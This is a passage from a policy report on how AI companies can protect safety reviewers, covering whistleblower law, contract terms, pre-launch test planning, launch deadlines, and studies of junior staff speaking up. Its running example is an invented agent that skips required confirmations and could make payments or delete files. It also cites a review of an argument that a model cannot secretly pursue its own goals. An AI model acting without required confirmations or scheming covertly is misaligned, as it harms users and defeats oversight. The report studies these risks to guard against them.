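| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
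| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager above them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | The company's internal channel or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |
| Proof | Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Once the employee shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the company must prove it had good grounds | Similar to SB 53 |

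SB 53 protects employees whose job is to review safety, but it excludes contractors and may exclude a product engineer who happens to find the same danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Sayidali and colleagues criticise that threshold as too high. The law is a little broader than they suggest, since employees may also report breaches of the act, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Those developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

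The invented agent, which skips 3% of its confirmations, might empty some customers' bank accounts, but it would be unlikely to do $1 billion of damage in one incident. SB 53 therefore probably wouldn't protect the reviewer who placed the hold. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a consumer protection law, for example.

The European rules require the least proof from the employee. Once she shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the company must justify its actions. She can go straight to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent. She is not liable for revealing confidential information if she had reasonable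 grounds to think it necessary for exposing the breach. But she must reasonably believe that there is a breach, and an agent can be dangerous without being illegal. The directive may also do little to help a reviewer who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract.

The U.S. Senate bill would protect warnings about dangers that no law yet forbids, so an employee would not need to find a breach. The employee would complain first to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, double their lost pay and compensation for legal costs. A company could not use a contract to take away these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

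In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called the defence bill the text's best chance of getting a vote. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, lists 22 groups that back the original bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another. There is no sign that Congress had enacted the whistleblower text by early December.

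Congress could also weaken existing protection. A draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) might have suspended parts of SB 53. That now looks less likely. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three main bills on advanced AI under discussion in December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

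None of these texts lists an outside evaluator such as METR among the people an employee may report to. SB 53 would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR just because they concerned safety, although it might have protected warnings he gave his own managers. More employees will soon face the same uncertainty, because the White House has told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

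### Data protection officers and bank risk heads

Data protection officers, who check that an organisation handles personal data lawfully, have protection that starts before anyone reports a breach. Under Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, an employer may not tell these officers how to do their work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. They report directly to the highest level of management.

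This rule has the usual weakness, because an employer can say that it dismissed the officer for something else. German law removes much of this weakness. A company that must have a data protection officer may dismiss an employee in that role only for a reason serious enough to justify ending the contract at once, and this protection lasts for a year after the employee leaves the role.

In 2018 the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, saying it was reorganising and would outsource the role. German courts thought this was not a serious enough reason under German law, and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether that law was compatible with the GDPR. In 2022 the court held that countries may protect officers even from dismissals unrelated to their work, as long as national law does not force an employer to keep an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails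 to do the job properly.

The court took the same view in 2023 in a case about X-FAB Dresden, a chip manufacturer. X-FAB had removed an officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The court added that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. Germany's highest labour court then ruled that the X-FAB officer could not hold both posts, so his removal stood.

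Under the German rule, a judge decides whether the employer's stated reason is good enough, which is much easier than working out the employer's hidden motive. A reorganisation is not a good enough reason, even if nobody meant any harm. The rule would have helped Korbak and his colleagues less, because mishandling secrets can be a serious enough reason, and a judge would still have to find out what they had done.

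Under the EU's 2013 capital requirements directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who oversee its managers. The head of risk can also go directly to those directors. A 2024 revision extended the protection from removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

To get board approval, a chief executive must explain the removal to people who may disagree. But the directive does not require a serious reason, and directors who hear only the chief executive's account will usually accept it. The directive also protects only the person at the top, so at the invented laboratory it would cover the head of review but none of the four people who tested the agent. An AI company would do better to require both a serious reason, as in the German test, and board approval, as at the banks, before removing any reviewer.

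### Terms a company could adopt

Employers in California can normally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so these terms should go into reviewers' contracts. A policy that management can rewrite would protect reviewers much less.

1. The company may dismiss, demote or transfer a reviewer against her will only for a serious reason and with the approval of the board's safety committee. Directors who are also executives do not vote.
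2. The reviewer first receives written reasons, which name the rule, the act, the date and the evidence. She has ten working days to reply and may speak to the committee herself.
3. The committee appoints an investigator who does no other work for the company. The investigator interviews the reviewer and sees all the evidence, including how the company treated other people who broke the same rule.
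4. For 12 months after a reviewer signs an adverse judgment, the investigator also examines any pay cut, poor appraisal or loss of access that she disputes. The company has to show that it would have done the same if she had approved the project.
5. The company may suspend a reviewer's access at once to protect secrets, but it keeps paying her. The suspension ends after 30 days unless the committee extends it.
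6. When the case is over, the committee tells staff what kind of rule was at issue and what the investigator concluded. Until then, managers do not discuss the allegations with colleagues or the press.
7. No severance agreement may stop a reviewer from speaking to the board, a regulator or a legislature, or make her give up shares that she has already earned.

The last term is a response to what happened to Daniel Kokotajlo when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount, but few people would take that risk.

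In the email case, the laboratory discovers on day 138 that the reviewer sent the test records and suspends her access that afternoon. The investigator learns that three engineers sent similar records to outsiders in the past year and each received a written warning. The committee therefore refuses the dismissal and gives her a warning too, without having to decide whether the chief product officer wanted revenge.

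If the laboratory had dismissed all three engineers, the committee would probably approve her dismissal as well. The investigator should still ask why the security team searched her messages. If the team searched them only because she had placed a hold, the laboratory would not have found the breach without it, so the committee should treat the dismissal as retaliation unless the breach was grave.

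The announcement to staff can be short, without naming the reviewer or revealing secrets. For example, the company could write, "An outside investigator found that a reviewer shared restricted records without approval, and that the company has treated others the same way." Her closest colleagues will know who it is, but they will also know that someone independent looked at the case. The reviewer should see the wording first and be free to disagree with it publicly.

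These terms would take little of the directors' time. If the laboratory dismisses 3% of its staff a year, it can expect to dismiss one of its 12 reviewers about once every three years (12 × 0.03 = 0.36 a year). Disputed appraisals will be more common, and the investigator can settle most of them from the paperwork.

How well these terms protect reviewers depends on the committee that applies them. A committee that overlaps with the company's board as much as OpenAI's does may be reluctant to overrule the chief executive on a personnel matter. No one has tested whether this combination of terms makes AI reviewers more willing to object. The German and banking rules show only that companies can operate under similar restrictions.

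### Talking to outside evaluators

Reviewers need to know before a conversation what they may say. Written rules also protect the company, because it can then enforce them without seeming to invent an offence. The following would suit the invented laboratory:

| Information | Who may share it with an approved evaluator | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anything already public | Any employee | None |
| Test results and records that the evaluator's contract covers | Named contacts | Note what was sent on the same day |
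| Designs of unreleased models, or records from other projects | Named contacts | Written approval from the head of review |
| Model weights, passwords and customers' data | Nobody by email or in conversation | Access only in a secured room or system, under a separate agreement |

When a case is unclear, an employee asks the head of review and gets a written answer within two working days. If no answer comes, the question goes to the board's safety committee, so that a manager can't delay an investigation by ignoring emails. An employee who follows the answer has not committed misconduct, even if the company later decides the answer was wrong.

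New rules apply only from the day the company announces them. This matters most in an emergency such as the Hugging Face investigation, when staff may have to share things that nobody foresaw. The company can issue temporary rules and correct them every few days, but it should judge each email by the rules in force when it was sent.

The rules should also distinguish working with an evaluator from reporting a danger. If the chief product officer tells a contact to withhold the 6 failures from the evaluator, the contact may need to go to the board or a regulator, and no confidentiality rule should prevent her from doing so.

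### Secrets and poor performance

An AI company has to act quickly against leaks because a competitor could copy a stolen design, and an attacker could exploit a description of a security flaw within hours. The terms therefore allow immediate suspension, so that a suspect does not keep full access while an investigator spends three weeks on interviews. Even a paid suspension harms the reviewer, because colleagues notice it and her projects go on without her. If she had an open hold on an agent, another reviewer should take it over so that her suspension does not release the agent.

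Written reasons can create a security problem, because showing the evidence to a reviewer suspected of leaking may reveal how the company detects leaks or identify a colleague who reported her. The investigator can withhold those details but must tell her enough to answer the charge. For example, the investigator can say "You sent the agent's test records to an outsider on 4 March" without naming the software that detected it. Telling her only that the company has lost trust in her does not give her a specific charge to answer.

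Poor work is harder to deal with, because a reviewer who expects a bad appraisal could place a hold to gain 12 months of extra protection. The committee should therefore look at records from before the hold. If her manager had already documented missed deadlines and misread test results in two earlier reviews, the company can easily show that it would have acted anyway. If the first criticism of her work appears the week after the hold, the company should have to explain the timing.

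A sponsor may describe a reviewer's strictness as poor work. Repeating some of the reviewer's tests helps to tell the two apart. Suppose two reviewers each place nine holds in a year, and a second team reruns their tests. The team confirms the problem in eight of the first reviewer's cases, so the sponsor has to put up with her. It confirms only two of the second reviewer's, and most of the other seven came from his misreading the records. He needs training and, if that fails, a different job. The committee should be willing to approve his removal, because engineers will stop taking holds seriously if most of them turn out to be mistakes.

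## Fixing the tests and the timetable before launch

A sponsor who cannot choose, pay or dismiss the reviewers may still control the schedule. Testing comes last, so when a company sets a launch date before testing begins, each day the engineers run late leaves one less day for testing.

Less time usually means fewer trials, and a small test can easily miss a fault. Suppose the invented agent skips 3% of its confirmations. It would complete 200 trials without a skip only about 0.2% of the time, but it would complete 50 without one about 22% of the time (0.97^50 ≈ 0.22). Reviewers might then approve it in good faith.

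An approaching launch can also reverse the burden of proof. Early in a project, the product team has to show that its system is safe, but once customers are waiting, people may ask the reviewers to show that it is unsafe, which is often impossible.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas leak through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch in a telephone conference with NASA the evening before. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later questioned the people who took part in the call.

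Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, couldn't put a number on his concern when asked. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold seals sprang back into shape. Someone also pointed out that soot had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), which seemed to weaken the link with cold.

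These were reasonable questions, but Thiokol could not answer them in one evening. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its objection, so NASA never had to overrule it.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he noticed the reversal only days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals had not failed, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that they all would fail would have been wrong. Thiokol's engineers had evidence of a serious risk, but nobody could have proved that the next morning's launch would end in disaster.

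Boisjoly described the same reversal as Lund, although Lund was explaining a fatal decision after the event and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The missing data on cold seals should have been a reason not to launch, but in the meeting it weakened the engineers' case for waiting. An AI company can prevent this by requiring a launch to wait if any agreed test has been left out.

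### Medicines approved just before a deadline

Challenger is a single case, but researchers have also studied the effect of deadlines across many drug-approval decisions. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which in return aims to decide on most applications within a set time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. In the original article, their odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times those of other drugs, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because withdrawals are rare.

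Agency staff disputed the finding and said the data contained errors. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged mistakes and published a correction but stood by their main conclusion. The 5.5 figure is therefore an unreliable measure of the effect's size.

In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Records of the agency's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might cut short the last stage of discussion. In 2021 Cohen, Gurun and Li found that drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more reports of serious harm.

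None of these researchers could assign deadlines at random. Difficult applications may take longer and finish close to the deadline, which would make those drugs look worse even if the reviews were equally careful. This explains the December surge less well, because a drug's dangers have little to do with the time of year. Deadlines also get useful medicines to patients sooner.

The drug reviewers worked for a regulator, not for the companies whose products they judged. If a deadline alone can make them less careful, it could plausibly do the same to reviewers whose own employer wants the launch. Nobody has measured this at an AI company, where reviews may take days instead of months.

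### Why a fresh decision-maker may help

A sponsor who has spent a year on a product may find it hard to stop, even when the tests go badly. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment on this tendency, known as escalation of commitment. Participants imagined managing a company's money and chose which of two product programmes would get extra development funds. They then read five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two. Other participants read the results and divided the money after someone else had made the first choice. People gave a failing programme far more money if they had picked it themselves.

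Other researchers have had trouble repeating this result. Singer and Singer (1986) reran the condition in which people had chosen the failing programme and saw no escalation of commitment. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no detectable effect of who had made the first choice. Participants gave more to whichever programme was doing well. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose methods were registered in advance, reports partial support for Staw.

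Staw asked the people who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing, and Białek and colleagues left that step out. A sponsor such as a chief product officer has usually justified a product many times, to the board and to customers, so Staw's set-up may be closer to a real launch. But the effect may also be small or appear only in some settings.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments on five ways to help senior executives abandon a failing new product. Giving the executives better information did little, and so did having them commit at launch to stopping rules they had written themselves. The two most effective methods were having them commit in advance to a rule that was already fixed and giving the decision to a new person. Bringing in a new person worked slightly better, but neither method completely removed the bias toward continuing. The experiments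 concerned products that were already on sale and failing commercially, so they apply only indirectly to safety reviews, but they are a reason not to let the chief product officer write the agent's limits alone.

A new person helps only if they do not already favour the project. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2008) found that people who liked the first choice but had not made it put in about as much additional money as those who had made it. Someone the laboratory hired to sell the agent would therefore be a poor choice, even if they joined last week. Asking sponsors to account for how they reached a decision is not a reliable substitute. *Deescalation strategies* reported that this reduced escalation of commitment, but a 2021 replication attempt failed, although the second of its two experiments held people to account more strictly than the original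 had.

### Testing time at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2024 the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post report on the tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to three people familiar with the matter, some safety staff felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The testers completed the tests in one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

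A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough, but the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it". The team had done dry runs, booked human testers in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

The company also planned to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. This is worth copying because a sponsor who has something else to launch has less reason to fight over the result.

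In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless".

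The number of days spent on a test is a crude measure of its quality. Automated tests can run thousands of trials overnight, and a modest update may need less work than a new kind of model. More time might not have exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew that same month, since nobody had planned a test for it. But people still need time to read the records and investigate odd results, however fast the tests run.

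OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published comparable figures for their 2026 models. What is known for that year is mostly about delays:

- In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.
- The model that OpenAI held back in September was GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*, reports. The headline of the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests a cancellation instead of a delay.
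- On 30 November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

These decisions show that AI companies can move a launch date, even for their most important products. They do not show how long reviewers had before each decision or whether they asked for the delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That is better than an unconditional date, but it lets the company decide in January what would satisfy it. A list of the protections that must work, and the tests that would show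 they do, would be harder to weaken.

Both companies are also giving more work to outside evaluators. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. If experts disagree about what a test result means, it is even more important to decide how to interpret the result before anyone sees it.

### How many trials the agent needs

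Bad luck could explain the agent's 6 skips in 200 trials, as the chief product officer might argue, but this is unlikely. If the true rate were exactly at the 1% limit, the reviewers would expect about 2 skips and would see 6 or more only about 1.6% of the time.

A less dramatic result would have been harder to interpret. Suppose the laboratory accepts a result as proof only if an agent with a true skip rate of 1% would produce one at least that extreme less than 5% of the time. With 5 skips, the reviewers could not have proved that the agent was over its limit, because an agent at 1% would skip 5 or more about 5.2% of the time. Even with no skips, the sponsor could not have proved that it was under the limit, because an agent at 1% would have no skips about 13% of the time, so no result could have cleared the agent. Any result from 0 to 5 skips would therefore have proved neither side's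 case, and whichever side had the burden of proof would have lost.

A clean run counts as proof by this standard only if 0.99^n is below 0.05, where n is the number of trials. That takes 299 trials, which is why the reviewers ask for 300 in their hold. The calculation assumes the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the laboratory repeats 30 situations ten times each, it learns much less about untested situations.

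The laboratory can run 40 trials a day. The engineers finish their fix on day 25, so the new trials start on day 26. The table compares three possible tests, including a longer one that allows one skip.

| Test after the fix | Days needed | Last day | Chance that an agent at 1% passes | Chance that an agent at 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trials, no skips | 5 | Day 30 | 13% | 82% |
| 300 trials, no skips | 8 | Day 33 | 5% | 74% |
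| 473 trials, at most one skip | 12 | Day 37 | 5% | 92% |

The first test would pass an agent at the limit more than twice as often as the second, though it has the appeal of ending on the planned launch day. With the second test, the agent has about a one in four chance of failing even if the fix has brought the rate down to 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. A sponsor who is confident in the fix might therefore prefer to spend another four days on the longest test. The laboratory should make that choice before the trials start, because once the agent has skipped a confirmation, everyone knows which test it needs in order to pass.

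Repeated attempts weaken any of these tests. If the engineers make only a superficial change after each failed test, an agent whose failure rate stays at 1% has about a 22% chance of passing the 300-trial test at least once in five attempts. The reviewers should see a record of every attempt, and after a second failed test the engineers should have to explain what they changed and why it should work before they can try again.

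### Who should have planned the extra days

The fix takes seven days and the new trials take eight. If the reviewers need two more days to read the records, a failed first test adds 17 days, moving the project from day 18 to day 35. The chief product officer had allowed 12 days, which was enough only if the agent passed the first time.

The sponsor should plan for those days, because the sponsor sets the launch date and directs the engineers. But the sponsor cannot know how many trials a convincing test needs, so the reviewers should have given that number on day 1. They share the blame for accepting a 200-trial test that could never have cleared the agent. A first test of 300 trials would have had to start on day 11 instead of day 14 to produce a result by day 18.

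The laboratory could also have paid for twice the computing power, which would have let it run 300 trials in four days and finish on day 29. That helps only if computers can grade the trials. If a person has to check each one, the sponsor also needs to book more people, and day 25 is too late to start looking for them.

### A test plan for the first day

A short written plan would have settled most of this before anyone had a result to defend. The reviewers draft it, the product team comments, and the head of review decides any disagreement. For the agent it might look like this:

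| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of trials in which the agent acts without a required confirmation |
| Limit and sample | Below 1%, shown by 300 trials without a skip |
| Choice of trials | The reviewers choose them, and the product team does not see them beforehand |
| If the agent fails | A fix and 300 new trials, for which the sponsor reserves 17 days and the computing time |
| Fallback | A version that cannot make payments or delete files, which the reviewers test alongside the full one |
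| What cancels a pass | A new model, new tools, new instructions or any change to the confirmation step |

The reviewers keep the exact test situations secret because engineers who know them can fix those and miss others. If the agent passes but the reviewers notice a danger that the plan left out, they can still withhold approval, but they should explain the danger in writing and propose a test for it. The plan also protects the sponsor, since reviewers cannot raise the number of trials from 300 to 1,000 after a clean run just because they feel uneasy.

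The last entry in the table follows a recommendation from outside reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers wanted the company to state what behaviour would invalidate the argument, because developers were working to improve many of the abilities the model supposedly lacked. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the argument in deciding whether to release the model. An AI company can avoid that confusion by naming in the plan the decision each test will inform.

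### A minimum review period

The reviewers also need a guaranteed minimum number of days with the finished product. Ten days would be suitable for the invented agent, starting when the reviewers receive the final version and full access to its test records. If the product changes, the period starts again. Under this rule, the fix on day 25 would have moved the earliest possible launch to day 35, whatever the chief product officer had promised.

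A LessWrong post by annawang (2026), *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes something similar for a company's own use of new models. The developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterward, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The law would set this period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models.

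A hash makes it easy to check whether the company launched the model it tested. For an agent, the company should also record the model's instructions and tools, because changing either can change the agent's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

Ten days is a judgment call, and it would be too short for the most powerful models. The outside review of the Gemini argument took six people about one day a week for three months, which is about 13 full working days each. They were checking a published argument, without rerunning the company's tests.

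If every repair restarts the clock, an engineer who finds a small fault on day nine may keep quiet about it to avoid waiting another ten days. The head of review should therefore be able to approve a shorter period for a narrow repair after checking what has changed. The sponsor should not decide which repairs count as narrow.

Urgent repairs need an exception as well. Under annawang's proposal, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, but only to respond to a specific incident. A higher body would then confirm or revoke the permission. A company could give this role to its board's safety committee.

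### No public date before the judgment

A public launch date makes delay embarrassing for the whole company, including people who had no opinion about the product before. The company should therefore wait for the reviewers' judgment before it announces a date or books launch parties and advertising that it cannot cancel. Until then, the sales team can tell customers that the agent will be available "within two weeks of passing its safety review".

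Because of this rule, a large customer that needs to schedule staff training may choose a competitor that offers a firm date. The chief product officer can give such a customer a range that allows for one failed test, such as day 30 to day 35, and state in the contract that the review may delay the launch further. Rumours about the date will still get out, but missing a rumoured date is easier than breaking a signed promise.

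### Correcting a faulty test

Sometimes the test really is wrong. Suppose the chief product officer reports on day 19 that a software fault kept the confirmation request from appearing in some trials, including 4 of the 6 that the agent failed. The same fault may have affected trials that the agent passed, which the product team had no reason to look for. Removing only the 4 failures would leave 2 skips in 196 trials, or about 1%, which could understate the skip rate.

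The laboratory should handle the complaint the same way regardless of who benefits. The sponsor describes the fault in writing. An engineer from outside the project then checks all 200 recordings without knowing which ones the agent failed. If the fault is real, the reviewers discard the whole run, repair the software and repeat the test at the full planned size. The old result stays on file with a note explaining why it no longer counts.

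The sponsor can ask for a correction to the test but not to the limit. If the chief product officer argues on day 19 that 3% was always good enough, the officer is asking to accept more risk, and the request should go through the same steps as an override. The laboratory can still decide that 1% is too strict for future agents, but it should make that decision between projects, when no launch depends on it.

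## Running a review meeting where junior staff can disagree

In March 2005 Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, went into an English hospital for a routine sinus operation. Once she was unconscious, two consultant anaesthetists could not get a breathing tube into her windpipe or give her enough oxygen without one. They kept trying to insert the tube. Nurses in the room knew she needed an emergency opening in her neck, but none of them got the consultants to make one, and she died of brain damage.

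The authority gradient between nurses and consultants helps explain why the nurses' knowledge made no difference, and safety reviewers work under a similar one. A test plan can fix the limit and the number of trials in advance, but the reviewers still have to meet and decide what the results mean. At the invented laboratory, the most senior of the four reviewers may be a well-known researcher, while the only one who has watched all 200 recordings of the agent joined in the spring.

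### Nurses given a dangerous order

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses who did not know they were taking part. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a "Dr Smith", whom none of them had met, telephoned each nurse during a night shift. He said he was in a hurry and told her to give a patient 20 mg of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 mg as the daily maximum, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them.

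Fear of the doctor explains only part of this. About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest assumed that any dose a doctor ordered must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused.

Hofling's team described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because these were different people, mostly students, and had no impatient doctor on the phone. Still, it gives a company reason not to rely on its reviewers' assurances that they would speak up.

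In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment under more ordinary conditions. They telephoned 18 nurses, used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar drug. The nurses could talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the overdose.

Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues together, so nobody can tell which change mattered. At least two of these changes have counterparts in a safety review. Reviewers who understand a system can recognise a bad result, much as the nurses recognised an excessive dose of Valium, and a reviewer working on the same question as a colleague can ask whether the result looks wrong to her too.

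### Trainees facing a senior's mistake

Later researchers used simulated operations, with a mannequin as the patient and an actor as the senior doctor. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) tested whether 49 trainee anaesthetists at two Ontario universities would carry out a plainly wrong order. The actor, posing as a newly hired senior anaesthetist, told them to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused it. The researchers randomly assigned each trainee to work with either a team that behaved hierarchically or a more equal one.

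Most trainees in both groups gave the blood, and working in the more equal team made no detectable difference to how firmly they objected. Final-year trainees challenged the order more effectively than second-year trainees. In interviews afterwards, some trainees said they had phrased objections as questions so that they would not look like challenges. Others said they had relied on someone else in the room to step in.

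In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) varied the senior doctor's behaviour instead. Each of 34 trainees had four chances to challenge a consultant who was making clear mistakes in an airway emergency. The consultant was strict and dismissive with some trainees, and open and friendly with others. The researchers scored the challenges on a scale where 3 means, roughly, a single question or objection that the trainee does not pursue. The typical trainee's best score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the friendly one. If the consultant's manner made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 6% of the time.

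With only 34 trainees, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But the challenges were weak in both groups, so a company should not expect much from a chair who is merely approachable.

Trainees do not always give way. Simply Psychology also describes a 2022 experiment by Violato and colleagues in which 38 of 59 students directly challenged a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. In a larger study of experienced staff, Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had a senior doctor give 48 resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and half followed it. The proportion who object seems to depend heavily on the situation, so we cannot use these figures to predict how many AI reviewers would object.

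Simulations leave out the consequences of objecting. Sydor and colleagues tried to make the consequences feel real by telling trainees they would soon be working with the new senior doctor, but revealed the deception straight afterwards. No trainee had to keep working under a boss they had embarrassed. But the trainees also knew that no patient could die, which may have made them less willing to challenge the doctor. The scenarios lasted minutes, whereas AI reviewers usually have days to check a suspicion and can put it in writing. That should make objecting easier, but their careers may depend on the sponsor's goodwill for much longer.

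### What training has achieved

Hospitals teach staff set ways to object, such as the two-challenge rule. *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, from the US government's health research agency (AHRQ), requires a person whose concern goes unheard to state it at least twice and, if the outcome is still unacceptable, to take it to a supervisor.

In 2009 Pian-Smith and colleagues taught this rule to 40 trainee anaesthetists between two simulated operations. The trainees challenged senior doctors more effectively in the second operation than in the first. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so practice alone might explain the improvement. The researchers had also told the trainees to expect opportunities to speak up.

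*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) reports a stricter test, run in Boston. Of 71 practising anaesthetists, 35 attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation and 36 attended it afterwards. The operation included three events that called for an objection, one each involving a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three. The anaesthetists most often blamed their silence on being unsure about the problem, and said a second opinion was one of the things that would help.

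In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) compared 14 attempts to make health workers more willing to speak up, including both Boston studies, and found mixed results. They point out that only a quarter of Raemer's anaesthetists spoke up to their fellow anaesthetist. Equal rank therefore does not guarantee candour, and reviewers may find it as awkward to contradict each other as to contradict the sponsor.

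Some training has improved people's attitudes to speaking up without changing their behaviour. O'Connor and colleagues showed newly qualified doctors videos in which senior doctors described struggling to assert themselves early in their careers. In one comparison, doctors who had taken the training felt more positive about speaking up to seniors than those who had not yet taken it, but they did no better in exercises that tested their behaviour. A company that measures its training with a staff survey could therefore wrongly conclude that its reviewers are now willing to object.

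Training people to speak up has had mixed results. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (Chen, Wu and Kang, 2023) combined 11 studies and found that nurses' behaviour improved but their attitudes and confidence did not. Longer and more varied courses worked better. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that trainees who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than those who had taken only general teamwork training. But in *Simulation-based education to train learners to "speak up" in the clinical environment* (Oner, Fisher and Atallah, 2018), maternity nurses trained with simulations had speaking-up scores no different from those of an untrained group.

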